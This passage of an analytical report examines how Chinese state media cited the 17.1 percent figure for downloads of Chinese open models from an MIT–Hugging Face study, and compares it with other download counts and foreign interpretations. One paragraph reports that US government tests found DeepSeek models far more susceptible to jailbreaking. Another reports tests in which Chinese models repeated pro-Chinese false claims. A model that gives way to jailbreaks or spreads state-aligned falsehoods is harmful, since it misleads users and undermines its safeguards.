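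CGTN repeated the figure on 28 April, again without a source. Wang Weiming, MIIT's chief engineer, announced it at a State Council press conference on 20 July, the first time it was attributed to a named official. According to People's Daily Online's Japanese-language report *中国、AIオープンソースLLMの世界累計ダウンロード数が100億回を突破* (2026), Wang listed it among the results of "AI+", alongside the adoption of AI by over 30 percent of larger manufacturers. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) carried the announcement in English. In November the People's Daily attributed the figure to the ministry as well. When Xinhua's website republished that article, its headline included the figure, unlike the one on the People's Daily's own site.

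The 10 billion figure is not comparable with the 2.2 billion downloads in the MIT–Hugging Face study, because that would mean Chinese models had more than four times as many downloads as all the world's models combined.

The two totals use different counting methods. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, because software often fetches models automatically. A company's testing system might download the same model 500 times in a day, which would add 500 to a raw total and one to theirs. Their data cover only Hugging Face and end in August 2025. Xinhua, CGTN and the People's Daily don't say which platforms the ministry included, when its count began or whether it removed repeated downloads.

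Downloads from Hugging Face alone can't easily account for the 10 billion figure. Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026) reported on 13 January that Qwen, by then the world's most popular open model family, had 700 million downloads on the platform. In December, Qwen had more downloads than the next eight most popular developers combined. Ten billion was about 14 times Qwen's total, so much of the figure must have come from other platforms or a much looser way of counting.

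Other platforms could plausibly account for many of the downloads. China has its own model-sharing sites, such as ModelScope, and Chen and He reported that the national open-source AI community had over 11 million users and hosted more than 70,000 models. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, shows how much the choice of platform matters, giving Qwen about 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 and more than 3 billion on all platforms since its first release. If many of the ministry's 10 billion downloads were on Chinese sites, "global downloads" may include a great deal of use inside China, which would be real adoption but poor evidence of influence abroad.

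The figure also stayed the same for most of the year. Xinhua reported in January that downloads had passed 10 billion, and the People's Daily reported the same in November. Qwen alone added about 2 billion downloads on Hugging Face between those reports, so a total that was correct in January should have been well above 12 billion by the autumn. "More than 10 billion" was still true, but it had become more a slogan than a measurement, and nobody could use it to tell whether Chinese models were gaining or losing ground.

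### From overtaking America to shared benefit

Over the spring and summer, state media replaced the 17.1 percent figure with newer ones. CGTN's April report used a figure from Hugging Face, which credited Chinese models with 41 percent of language-model downloads on the platform over the past year. The People's Daily's He Yin column did the same in June. Its English version, People's Daily's *China committed to open-source development for greater innovation, shared gains* (2026), leads with the 41 percent and then cites the MIT–Hugging Face study's finding that China had passed the United States "for the first time", but omits the study's percentages. A reader would naturally assume that the study had found a lead of similar size, but the lead it found was 1.3 percentage points.

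In August, Chen and He went further by applying the phrase "first time" to the 41 percent figure itself. Chinese outlets had reported that milestone nine months earlier, using a different count.

Wei had presented the lead mainly as proof of China's progress, with benefits for other countries coming afterwards, but the He Yin column in June made those benefits the main point. The columnist wrote that open source was more than a way of developing technology and reflected a philosophy of shared progress. AI, the column said, should be an international public good and not "a game for rich countries and rich people". Since pen-name commentaries outrank guest articles, the column is probably the better guide to the official message by mid-2026.

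The commentary is also less mild than Wei's article, which blamed nobody. The columnist criticised "certain countries" that put up technological barriers and break up supply chains. In Entman's terms, the frame now included someone to judge as well as someone to praise. The argument works rather well against American export controls, because giving models away contrasts with withholding chips. It is harder to reconcile with the comparison that opens the same commentary, which presents China's contribution to everyone as a victory over one country.

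Wang Jian's interview in March had offered a way around this problem. Wang told Jiang that people who say "open source" in AI usually mean open weights. He argued that opening weights is more generous than publishing code, because it gives away the computing power and electricity used to train the model as well as a programmer's work. An open-weight release falls short of open source in the strict sense, but Wang cleverly made it sound like the larger gift. He has a point, since training a large model costs far more than most people could ever pay, but the release doesn't include the information needed to check what went into the model.

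The People's Daily broadened its measures of success over the summer. On 29 July it published an article on how Moonshot had made Kimi K3, which it presented as the open model with the most parameters in the world. Anyone could download the weights, but a model's size is a poor indicator of how many people did.

In the People's Daily article of 21 November, Gu Yekai told general readers that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights. Gu compared a model to a knowledgeable brain and the weights to its parameters, but did not mention training data, so readers would not learn what a stricter open-source release would add.

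Gu's evidence had changed almost completely since January. It now consisted of the ministry's 10 billion downloads, 29 straight weeks in first place on OpenRouter, and examples of use. The display maker BOE had built its own industrial model on a Chinese open model, and its factories were using AI to find and repair tiny screen defects. Meituan, a delivery company, had trained a very large model entirely on Chinese chips. These examples come much closer to showing a connection between open models and the rest of the industry than Wei's drones and scanners did, although BOE's and Meituan's are domestic.

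The article ends with a comment from Zhang Yunquan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that China was turning the vision of AI for everyone into concrete action. Gu doesn't cite the MIT–Hugging Face study or mention the United States.

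## How researchers and governments abroad read the same lead

Researchers and officials outside China mostly accept that Chinese open models lead in downloads. Few treat the lead as a measure of China's whole AI industry, as Wei does. They disagree about what caused the lead and who should worry about it.

### A lead that grew from below

Hugging Face staff published a three-part series on Chinese open models in January and February 2026 and called the ecosystem behind the lead "organic". Hugging Face wrote in the opening article that before DeepSeek released R1, most Chinese AI companies kept their models closed, and open models were mainly for researchers and a few niche uses. R1 lowered three barriers. DeepSeek shared its training methods as well as the weights, so other teams could reproduce advanced reasoning without training a huge model from scratch. The MIT licence let companies put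 R1 straight into products. Managers also stopped wondering whether a Chinese company could build such a model and began to consider how to build one well.

Companies then made similar choices without agreeing to do so. Hugging Face says they coordinated "by constraint", since they all had too few chips, tight budgets and the same regulators. Most of the leading developers adopted mixture of experts, a design that Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents as a natural way to save computing power. Such a model has many specialised parts and uses only a few for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time. Developers also used their largest models to train small ones that customers could run on modest machines.

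The companies' motives varied. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), Alibaba treated Qwen as a general foundation for other people's products and aligned it with its own cloud and chips. Tencent put DeepSeek's model into its apps first and stepped up its own releases only from May 2025. Baidu, whose chief executive had publicly argued against open source, reversed course, which could help it attract developers to its software and chips. Meituan and other app companies began training models on their own data once good reasoning was available at low cost. ByteDance released selected components and kept competing through its apps, including the chatbot Doubao, which passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. ByteDance's selective approach suggests that Beijing did not simply order the industry to open up.

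"Organic" development can still involve the state. Hugging Face credits years of government planning of data centres with providing the computing infrastructure that R1 then helped put to use. The company's business depends on open models, so it has a reason to prefer a story about a healthy community to one about rival states.

However, a Stanford University team without that commercial interest reached a fairly similar view. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models. They concluded that DeepSeek appeared to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and noted that China's premier invited its founder to a high-level meeting only after the V3 model had attracted attention. They still think the state played a substantial role, partly because it educated the engineers, funded public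 research and supported data centre construction.

### Why a company short of chips gives its models away

A company with the fifth-best model in the world and too few chips gains little by keeping the model closed. Most paying customers would choose a better one, and serving the rest would tie up the company's scarce chips. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own machines, and developers elsewhere will test, compress and adapt it at their own expense.

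China has a severe shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the country had only 5 percent as much as America, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Publishing a model's weights also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can inspect them and tune their hardware to run them. Chips from Huawei and Cambricon could run DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model the day it came out.

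Chinese companies also have to overcome distrust. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), said the company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning paid access to a model over the internet. Li's plan was to "expand the cake first" and then take a share of it. Zhipu had kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but reversed that decision after R1.

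Giving the models away may also cost Chinese developers less than it appears to. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a survey of possible motives by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, begins with DeepSeek's disclosure that R1 cost $294,000 to train. That sum covers turning the existing V3 model into a reasoning model but excludes the cost of V3 itself. Even with V3 included, the total was small next to spending on the largest American models.

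These reasons explain why a company that is behind would open its models, but not why it would keep them open after catching up. Alibaba has already kept one flagship, Qwen 3 Max, closed. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese reports of a dispute inside the company between engineers who want to release weights in full and managers who are more concerned about revenue from paid access. If openness is mainly a strategy for companies that are behind, the download lead is partly a sign of weakness, which is nearly the opposite of Wei's interpretation.

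### The two loops

In *Two Loops*, Luong makes the fullest case that the lead is a strategic problem for the United States. Luong argues that open models feed two cycles, one in software and one in factories, that strengthen each other.

The software cycle starts when a Chinese lab publishes a good model under a generous licence. Developers download it, adapt it and upload their versions, and other labs can build on the improved models. Their next releases are better and attract more developers. DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and claims the result can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance turned another small Qwen model into a tool for captioning videos, which became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. New companies also use popular free models to attract staff, customers and investors. Shares in MiniMax, a Shanghai developer,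 doubled on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026.

In the factory cycle, companies install AI on production lines, in warehouses and in robots. These systems produce data that developers couldn't collect from the web. Developers use it to train better models, which then go into more factories. Luong cites a factory in Guangdong where cameras and AI improved quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

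Small models connect the two cycles because the software cycle produces them and factories use them. A manufacturer can fine-tune a small open model for one task, such as spotting scratches, with a tiny fraction of the computing power that a leading chatbot needs. American export controls barely affect this process because they restrict the advanced chips needed to train the largest models. Luong mainly warns that the US government may be targeting the wrong thing.

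Some Chinese scholars see a similar division of strengths. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a commentary on Stanford's annual AI report, says the United States dominates digital AI while China is building an advantage in physical deployment. It puts China's share of the world's new industrial robots at 54.4 percent.

The factory cycle, however, depends on factories sharing their data. When a factory fine-tunes Qwen on its own computers, its inspections improve, but Alibaba learns nothing without that data. Luong acknowledges that Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data and quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who wrote in the People's Daily in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". One factory's saving of $140,000 is not enough to show that a national advantage is compounding.

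The evidence for the software cycle is stronger, but foreigners can join that cycle too, since an American company can take the latest Qwen model as easily as a Chinese company can. Luong calls it an open question whether China chose openness or adopted it out of necessity, and concedes that American products still lead in most kinds of AI application.

### Dependence and the "trap"

American legislators have gone further than Luong. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC [People's Republic of China] strategy to expand global dependence". In the foreword, the chairmen compare it to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which took years and billions of dollars to remove.

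The comparison with telecoms networks is only partly right, because a network usually needs its supplier for parts and updates, while a downloaded model keeps working if its maker disappears. Meinhardt and colleagues make a better version of the argument by pointing out that many people never handle the weights and instead use an open model through its developer's app or a Chinese cloud service. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models through its cloud business in South Africa. People who use a model this way hand over their data and can lose the service, much as they could with a closed model.

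In July 2026, just before the World AI Conference in Shanghai, The Economist called openness "a logical strategy for laggards" in its column *America's quest for AI dominance is scary. China is not the solution*. It warned that China's leaders would drop openness as soon as it threatened security or their own power. Chinese regulators had already made Meta undo its purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders, and had discussed limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models.

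Specialists took those discussions seriously. Cheung and Wang report that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about possible limits. At a roundtable in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed letting developers release basic models after filing with regulators, requiring security assessments and export controls for frontier models, and generally keeping the most sensitive technology closed. None of this has become law. Chatham House pointed out that restrictions would make Chinese models less attractive abroad and could reduce their global popularity, which gives Beijing a good reason to hesitate.

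State media responded to the column within days. Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) called the column a groundless smear and quoted Song Yang, an economist at Renmin University, as saying that China had consistently followed a "people-centered approach" to AI. The newspaper also cited Hugging Face's 41 percent figure and a BMW representative's praise for the cost efficiency of Chinese models. This doesn't answer the column's point about what Beijing might do later.

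Xinhua gave a better answer in August, when *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026) compared building on open weights to owning a house "rather than renting space in someone else's walled garden". This is a strong reply for existing models, because no government can recall a file that people have already downloaded. But models become outdated quickly, and a company that counts on next year's Qwen still depends on Alibaba and Beijing to release it. One of Xinhua's own examples, China's MAZU early-warning system, is also closer to renting, because weather services in more than 40 countries use it through the cloud.

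The commentary ends by predicting that "threat" narratives will collapse in the face of reality, and it cites "accumulating downloads" as part of that reality. Citing downloads answers anyone who thinks Chinese models are bad or unwanted, but it doesn't address the House committee's complaint that so many people use the models.

Xinhua had better support for its claims about American business, citing a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Li (2026) made a similar case in November in *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review. The committee itself found that cost, customization and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and that America lacks a competitive open alternative at the price buyers want. As of October, Washington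 had not imposed a general ban. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) describes its approach as a mix of technical defences, limits on government purchasing and support for American competitors.

The strongest evidence that China hopes to gain influence through free models comes from Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote. Zhang argues that countries that adopt the models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone. This argument is hard to reconcile with Xinhua's claim that developing countries can use the models entirely "on their own terms".

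### Political bias in products

Chinese models can carry political restrictions into products made elsewhere, because developers who want to release a model legally in China have to follow the country's content rules. The Decoder cites a test by NewsGuard, an American company that monitors misinformation, in which many Chinese language models repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese false claims 60 percent of the time. The Decoder argues that this is worse than ordinary propaganda because nobody has to plant it. A company could build a customer-service chatbot on a Chinese model without noticing that the chatbot had inherited the model's bias.

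The Economist's column reports that American researchers asked Miiloo, a talking AI doll exported from China, about Taiwan, and the doll replied that the island was "an inalienable part of China". The column doesn't name the model inside the doll, so the example shows how bias can reach children but not that it came from an open-weight model.

Meinhardt and colleagues take the risk seriously but think it is limited. Investigations have found that users can remove the censorship fairly easily, and many business customers don't mind it. They found no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems. They are more concerned about safety, citing US government tests in which DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more susceptible than comparable American models to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

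The Decoder's claim that anyone who runs a Chinese model automatically imports propaganda is too sweeping, because a model that inspects screens for defects won't be asked about Taiwan. The objection is much stronger for search tools, schoolbooks and news summaries, especially in small countries that can't afford to test what they adopt. Xinhua's August commentary calls Chinese models "effective, safe and affordable" but doesn't address their political answers. A convincing reply would require letting outsiders inspect the training data.

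### Companies, communities and repackagers

Longpre and colleagues, who reported the 17.1 percent figure, gave at least as much attention to a shift that has little to do with nationality. They found that companies' share of downloads fell from about 70 percent before 2022 to 37 percent in 2025, while the share of users with no listed affiliation rose from 17 to 39 percent. Much of the change followed the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in late 2022, after which thousands of hobbyists and small teams began making their own versions of it.

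Most people can't run a very large model in its original form, so new intermediaries such as lmstudio-community compress it, convert it to a convenient format and upload the result. Three of these groups accounted for over 22 percent of downloads in the study's final year, more than all Chinese developers combined. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 percent, slightly more than all American developers combined. Longpre and colleagues compare these groups to cloud providers because the groups influence which models ordinary users can easily get.

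The study measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and a market with many tiny developers scores close to 0. The index fell sharply as hobbyists joined in, then began to rise again in 2025. Longpre and colleagues attribute the rise to Chinese developers, chiefly DeepSeek and Qwen, but their figures suggest that these developers explain only part of it. In the final year, lmstudio-community's share would add about 0.027 to the index, while DeepSeek's 9.6 percent and Qwen's 4.6 percent would together add about 0.011. These contributions would change if downloads of repackaged copies, such as lmstudio-community's, counted towards the original developers.

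Other writers have suggested that the real contest is between open and closed models. Shao and Graylin raised the question in Fortune in August, in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China to open vs closed?* (2026). Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) combines this contest with the one between countries, describing a battle over access, openness and which country gains the most. Both countries have companies on each side. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, while Nvidia publishes open ones. In late 2025 Meta was reportedly planning to close its next flagship model, but it later signed the letter defending open weights. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, so it has good commercial reasons to side with Chinese developers on this issue and against some members of Congress.

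Nationality still matters because the intermediaries depend on whoever trains the original models. Beijing can order Alibaba to stop publishing weights, and no repackager could replace them. Power has shifted among companies and communities, but that shift depends on releases that a few large developers or their governments could stop.

### Where the readings part

Much of the argument is about tone, but the disagreements of substance are these:

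- What the figure counts. Meinhardt and colleagues repeat 17.1 percent as a share of all Hugging Face downloads, without the limit to recent models, and The Decoder gives China over 44 percent of downloads for popular new models, from the same project. Loose use of these figures is not peculiar to the Chinese press.
- What the lead shows. Wei sees national strength and Hugging Face a self-sustaining community, while The Economist's column sees the tactics of companies that are behind. Longpre and colleagues see a market in which a few Chinese developers have recently gained ground.
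- What caused it. The House committee and some Chinese officials and scholars are in odd agreement here, since both give the state much of the credit. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher and UN adviser, told the Global Times that "nationwide mobilization of resources" was one of China's unique advantages. Hugging Face and the Stanford team give more of the credit to companies and engineers.
- Where it leads. Luong expects a lasting industrial advantage if Washington does nothing. IRIS's *China’s AI Rise* (2026), from a French institute, expects weak demand at home to push China into exporting AI on a mass scale. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that the edge is only a year old and may not last. Longpre and colleagues suspect a cycle, in which a new technology scatters power among many developers and the leaders of the next wave gather it up again.

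## What the 17.1 percent counts

To rank countries using Hugging Face's download logs, Longpre and colleagues had to decide which downloads probably came from real users, how long after its release a model should count, and which country to credit when someone repackages another country's model. These decisions matter a great deal, because other counts of downloads from the same website put China's share at 41, 44 or 56 percent.

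### From the logs to 2.2 billion downloads

The researchers used weekly download totals for each model from June 2020 to August 2025. The rule of one download per user, per model, per day removes repeats within a day but not across days, so testing software that fetches a model every night for a year still adds 365 downloads. Longpre and colleagues wanted to keep repeats on different days because someone who keeps coming back to a model is probably using it, but a forgotten script that runs every night is counted the same way.

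The researchers dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. This cut the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but removed only 2.4 percent of downloads, so it can't have changed the national shares by much. They also had to leave out models that were no longer public when they collected the data. If a company published a popular model in 2022 and later withdrew it, its downloads are missing from every year.

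### The one-year filter

Many of the 2.2 billion remaining downloads were of very old models. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M when its developers test their code, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Such downloads made models from before 2023 look far more popular than they were.

The researchers' solution was the one-year filter, which counts a download only if the model was created in the year before the download. Downloads of a model created on 1 March 2024 stop counting after February 2025, however many people still use it. The researchers chose a year because developers can usually find a better or more efficient model well before then.

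One old model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, shows how much difference this makes. It is a small embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that the model was downloaded about 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026, years after its release, and that no model published in 2026 made the top 25. On 9 July it accounted for 9.1 percent of the downloads of the 3,000 most popular models, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*.

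Some of this traffic does reflect real use of AI. theCUBE Research points out that downloads tend to go to smaller, older and more stable models that companies have already built into their products. If a search tool has relied on the same embedding model for four years, the filter excludes its downloads. The study therefore measures which new models developers are taking up, and misses much of what they already depend on. This favors China, whose popular models are mostly recent, over the United States, which supplied many of the old ones. The filter is a sensible way to find out who is gaining ground, but readers of the People's Daily had no way of knowing that the study used it.

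In a later version of the paper, submitted to the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), Longpre and colleagues compared the one-year filter with a six-month filter and with no filter. The six-month filter showed the same trends, with sharper recent changes. Without a filter, early language and image models stayed prominent for years, which the researchers took as a sign of automated downloads. They discuss how the choice of filter affects concentration but not how it affects the order of countries, so the test doesn't settle whether China would still have led without one. China may well not have led, since most of those early models are American or European.

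The filter also lets in some old models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, is second on the study's list of the most downloaded models for 2024–25, with 2.4 percent. Someone probably uploaded a fresh copy, which counted as a new model.

### Which country gets the credit

The researchers looked up the website of each organization that had uploaded models and assigned it to the country of its headquarters. They did not assign individuals to any country, to protect their privacy, and they put organizations without a national base into an "international or online" category. The shares of all counted downloads came out as follows, with the one-year filter applied to both periods:

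| Developers | June 2020 to August 2025 | August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |

In the final year, China's share was nearly three times its share for the whole period, while America's was a little over half of its own whole-period share. This rapid shift is better evidence of China's rise than the 1.3-point lead. But American developers also lost share to international and online groups, whose share grew by more than 12 points. Much of what those groups upload is other people's models.

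Most downloads in the final year are not attributed to any country. Unaffiliated users and international groups account for 57.6 percent, which leaves 42.4 percent for organizations in a named country. China's 17.1 percent is about 40 percent of that remainder, and the United States' 15.8 percent is about 37 percent. Over the whole period, the same calculation gives the United States 55 percent and China less than 13 percent.

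China therefore leads by 17 percent to 16 if the total includes developers without a country, and by 40 percent to 37 if it doesn't. Both comparisons are accurate, but the second leaves out the hobbyists and volunteers who make both countries look small in the first, so the two countries look like the only ones that matter. The Chinese press did not use the 40 percent figure, although it is more impressive and comes from the same data.

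The lead is also small compared with the number of downloads that the researchers couldn't assign to a country. If they had known where the unaffiliated users lived, and Americans had led Chinese users by four percentage points within that group, the two countries would have switched places.

### Repackaged models

The largest repackager, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4 percent of downloads. It copies other developers' models and prepares them for LM Studio, a program that runs models on a personal computer. The study classes lmstudio-community as international, so downloads of its DeepSeek copies don't count toward China's 17.1 percent, nor do downloads of its copies of Meta's Llama models count toward America's 15.8 percent.

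The paper doesn't break down lmstudio-community's downloads by the origin of the models, but a fairly ordinary difference in which models LM Studio users prefer would have been enough to erase China's lead or make it look much stronger. If 46 percent of those downloads were copies of American models and 38 percent were copies of Chinese ones, crediting the original makers would have added about 7.5 points to the United States' share and about 6.2 to China's, putting both at 23.3 percent. With the proportions reversed, China's lead would have doubled to 2.6 points.

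The list of popular models suggests that repackagers distribute models from both countries. A compressed copy of a small Llama model had 1.0 percent of downloads in the final year, and a similar copy of a small Qwen model had 0.9 percent. A repackaged version of Wan 2.1, a Chinese video generator, had 1.2 percent.

Longpre and colleagues have a method for such cases, base-model attribution, which credits a download to the maker of the original model. In the TMLR version, they describe tracing the downloaded model back through its parents until they reach a model with no known parent. That model's developer and country get the credit. If a model has several parents, they follow the first one listed. If the uploader names no parent, the uploader keeps the credit.

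Attributing downloads to the base model's country can lower China's count. When DeepSeek released R1, it retrained some existing open models to reason in the same way, including a Llama model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Downloads of that model count as Chinese in the headline table, but would count as American under base-model attribution. Both choices are defensible, since Meta did the expensive original training and DeepSeek added the feature that people wanted.

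The researchers used base-model attribution for their charts of national shares over time, which also show China rising steeply, but not for the table that the 17.1 percent comes from. They have family trees only for the 2,875 most popular models, which human annotators examined. Those models account for about half of all downloads, so even a table that used this method would have had large gaps.

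### The press wording against the paper

To match the study, Wei's sentence would need to say that from August 2024 to August 2025, files uploaded by organizations headquartered in China accounted for 17.1 percent of filtered Hugging Face downloads of AI models less than a year old.

The most obvious difference is that Wei refers to "large language models", while the 17.1 percent also counts other kinds of models. In the annotated sample, image generators had 23.0 percent of downloads in 2025 and models that embed or classify text had 22.9 percent, both slightly ahead of text generators at 20.3 percent. Audio models had 9.2 percent. "Large" is also misleading, because the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion.

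The downloads are "global" only in the sense that people anywhere can use Hugging Face. The figure is based on where the models' developers are headquartered and does not show who downloaded the models. In its spring 2026 report on the state of open source, Hugging Face (2026) observed that models are typically used most in the region where they were developed. Some of China's share must therefore come from Chinese developers downloading Chinese models, although the report's text does not give a percentage.

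Wei is correct that China had passed the United States for the first time. The paper makes the same claim, and a separate count of language models by two American-focused researchers, described below, puts the crossover at almost the same time.

People with much better access to the data have also made mistakes. Four of the paper's authors wrote Hugging Face's spring report, which attributes 49.6 percent of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. In the paper, that is the share for the annotated sample of 2,875 models, which the researchers assembled by taking the top 200 for each week. Similar slips in a Chinese newspaper are therefore weak evidence of an intention to mislead.

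### The researchers' own caution

In the first version of their paper, Longpre and colleagues described a rebalancing of "economic power" and measured "market power". In the more cautious TMLR version, they mostly replaced these terms with "usage share". They now treat downloads as a proxy for relative attention and reuse on one platform, not as a direct measure of use or revenue.

The revised paper also qualifies the comparison between countries, adding "in our download-based attribution" to the first version's claim that China had surpassed American developers for the first time. It describes the national figures as a record of where organizations are headquartered, not a complete account of who did the work. Under this method, a multinational team counts toward only one country, and a volunteer doesn't count toward any.

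In a new sentence, the researchers "explicitly caution" against treating national download shares as "direct measures of geopolitical strength, commercial value, or downstream social impact". Wei's claim about the "overall strength" of China's AI industry is very close to the first of these. Wei may have written the article before the researchers added this sentence, but the November version already described downloads as only a proxy for use and warned against nationalistic readings.

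Wei used an academic study to support a conclusion that its authors have since declined to draw, and the prestige of MIT and Hugging Face doesn't make that conclusion more credible. The conclusion could still be true, and a download share could be one piece of evidence for national strength if other evidence pointed the same way.

### Why other counts give 41 or 44 percent

Longpre and colleagues also launched a public dashboard of their data. A table from the dashboard, published in The Decoder, shows 2.7 billion downloads (44.2 percent) for Chinese models in 2025 and 1.7 billion (27.9 percent) for American models. Like the paper, the table includes only downloads in a model's first year.

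In a footnote, the researchers warn that the dashboard gives "slightly different results" because it relies on public data, which are less precise than Hugging Face's internal logs. But the dashboard's figure for China is 44.2 percent, more than two and a half times the paper's 17.1 percent. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, explain that the public data include repeated downloads by the same user. The dashboard's total for 2025 alone is about 6.1 billion downloads, nearly three times the paper's total for five years.

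Removing repeat downloads changes the shares because some models have many more of them than others. A company's server might fetch a Qwen model again each time it starts, which could add hundreds of downloads a week. Someone who gets a model through LM Studio usually downloads it once and keeps it. Counting repeats lowers the share for unaffiliated users from 33.8 percent to 13.9 percent and the share for international groups from 23.8 percent to 7.2 percent, so the Chinese and American shares both rise. China's rises far more, and the available explanations don't account for the difference.

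Chinese models could be more common in automated systems, which would be a kind of real adoption. Praas and colleagues also mention that some people may download a model many times to inflate its numbers, though they don't accuse any country's developers of doing so. The periods differ too, since the paper's year includes the last months of 2024, before R1 came out. Praas and colleagues also write of "top" models, so the dashboard's figures may leave out less popular ones. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each difference contributes.

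The 41 percent figure is harder to explain. Hugging Face's spring report puts Chinese models at 41 percent of downloads in the past year but doesn't state how it removed repeats, whether it used the one-year filter, or how it treated repackaged models. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, a short summary on a site for programmers, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5 percent.

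Those two shares add up to 77.5 percent, leaving only 22.5 percent for everybody else, although the same report attributes about half of all-time downloads to developers without a clear national base. Hugging Face may have excluded such developers from the 41 percent. In the paper's data, China and the United States together have 77.6 percent of the downloads credited to a named country. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the two periods overlap by only about six months and a raw count like the dashboard's would also have reduced the share of individuals.

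A reader therefore can't take the 41 percent as growth from 17.1. China's share probably rose in late 2025, but most of the apparent jump could come from a different way of counting. In August, Stan (2026) still gave the figure as the current share in *Hugging Face CEO*, an article for the technology site The Next Web.

### Language models alone

A narrower count gives China a bigger lead. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading language models released since ChatGPT and leaves out image generators and embedding models. It compares only China, the United States and Europe, so individual uploaders don't appear. Lambert and Brand use the data to argue for more investment in American open models, which gives them some reason to emphasize a Chinese lead, but they publish their list of models and explain their methods in detail.

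By their count, China passed the United States in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million, which gives China about 56 percent of the combined total. In the preceding 12 months, Chinese models gained about 1.05 billion downloads and American models about 550 million.

If Wei had wanted a figure for large language models, a count like this one would have been more suitable and would have made China look much stronger. The mistake about model types in the People's Daily and China Daily therefore probably understated China's position.

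Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files, so automated downloads inflate their totals. Up to July 2025 they removed abnormal spikes from the daily figures, but from August they added unfiltered downloads to the earlier total. China's lead grew from 23 million downloads at the time of the change to 428 million in March 2026, and some of that growth may be noise that the older method would have removed. But the change also applied to American models, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

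Classifying models by country is also difficult. Lambert and Brand list Hugging Face's SmolLM models as European, although the company is usually described as American. They concede that classifying by headquarters is imperfect because it doesn't reflect the nationality of the people who built a model.

The counts are easiest to compare by the number of Chinese downloads for every 100 American ones:

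| Count | Period | China | United States | Chinese downloads per 100 American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, whole period | June 2020 to August 2025 | 6.3% | 27.5% | 23 |
| Longpre and colleagues, final year | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 108 |
| Hugging Face, spring report | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 112 |
| Public dashboard, from The Decoder | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 158 |
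| Lambert and Brand, language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% | 159 |

All four counts that include much of 2025 put China first, even though they use different filters. China's first place is therefore fairly certain, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the method. The figure the People's Daily chose shows the smallest lead of the four.

All of them rely on Hugging Face, however, and cumulative totals mostly reflect small models. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are cheap to run and common in automated tests. To compare models more fairly, they divide each model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. After six months, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had about 20 times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model, while DeepSeek's V3.2 never reached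 the tenth-ranked model's level. China's lead in total downloads therefore doesn't mean that developers prefer Chinese models at every size.

### The summer and fall of 2026

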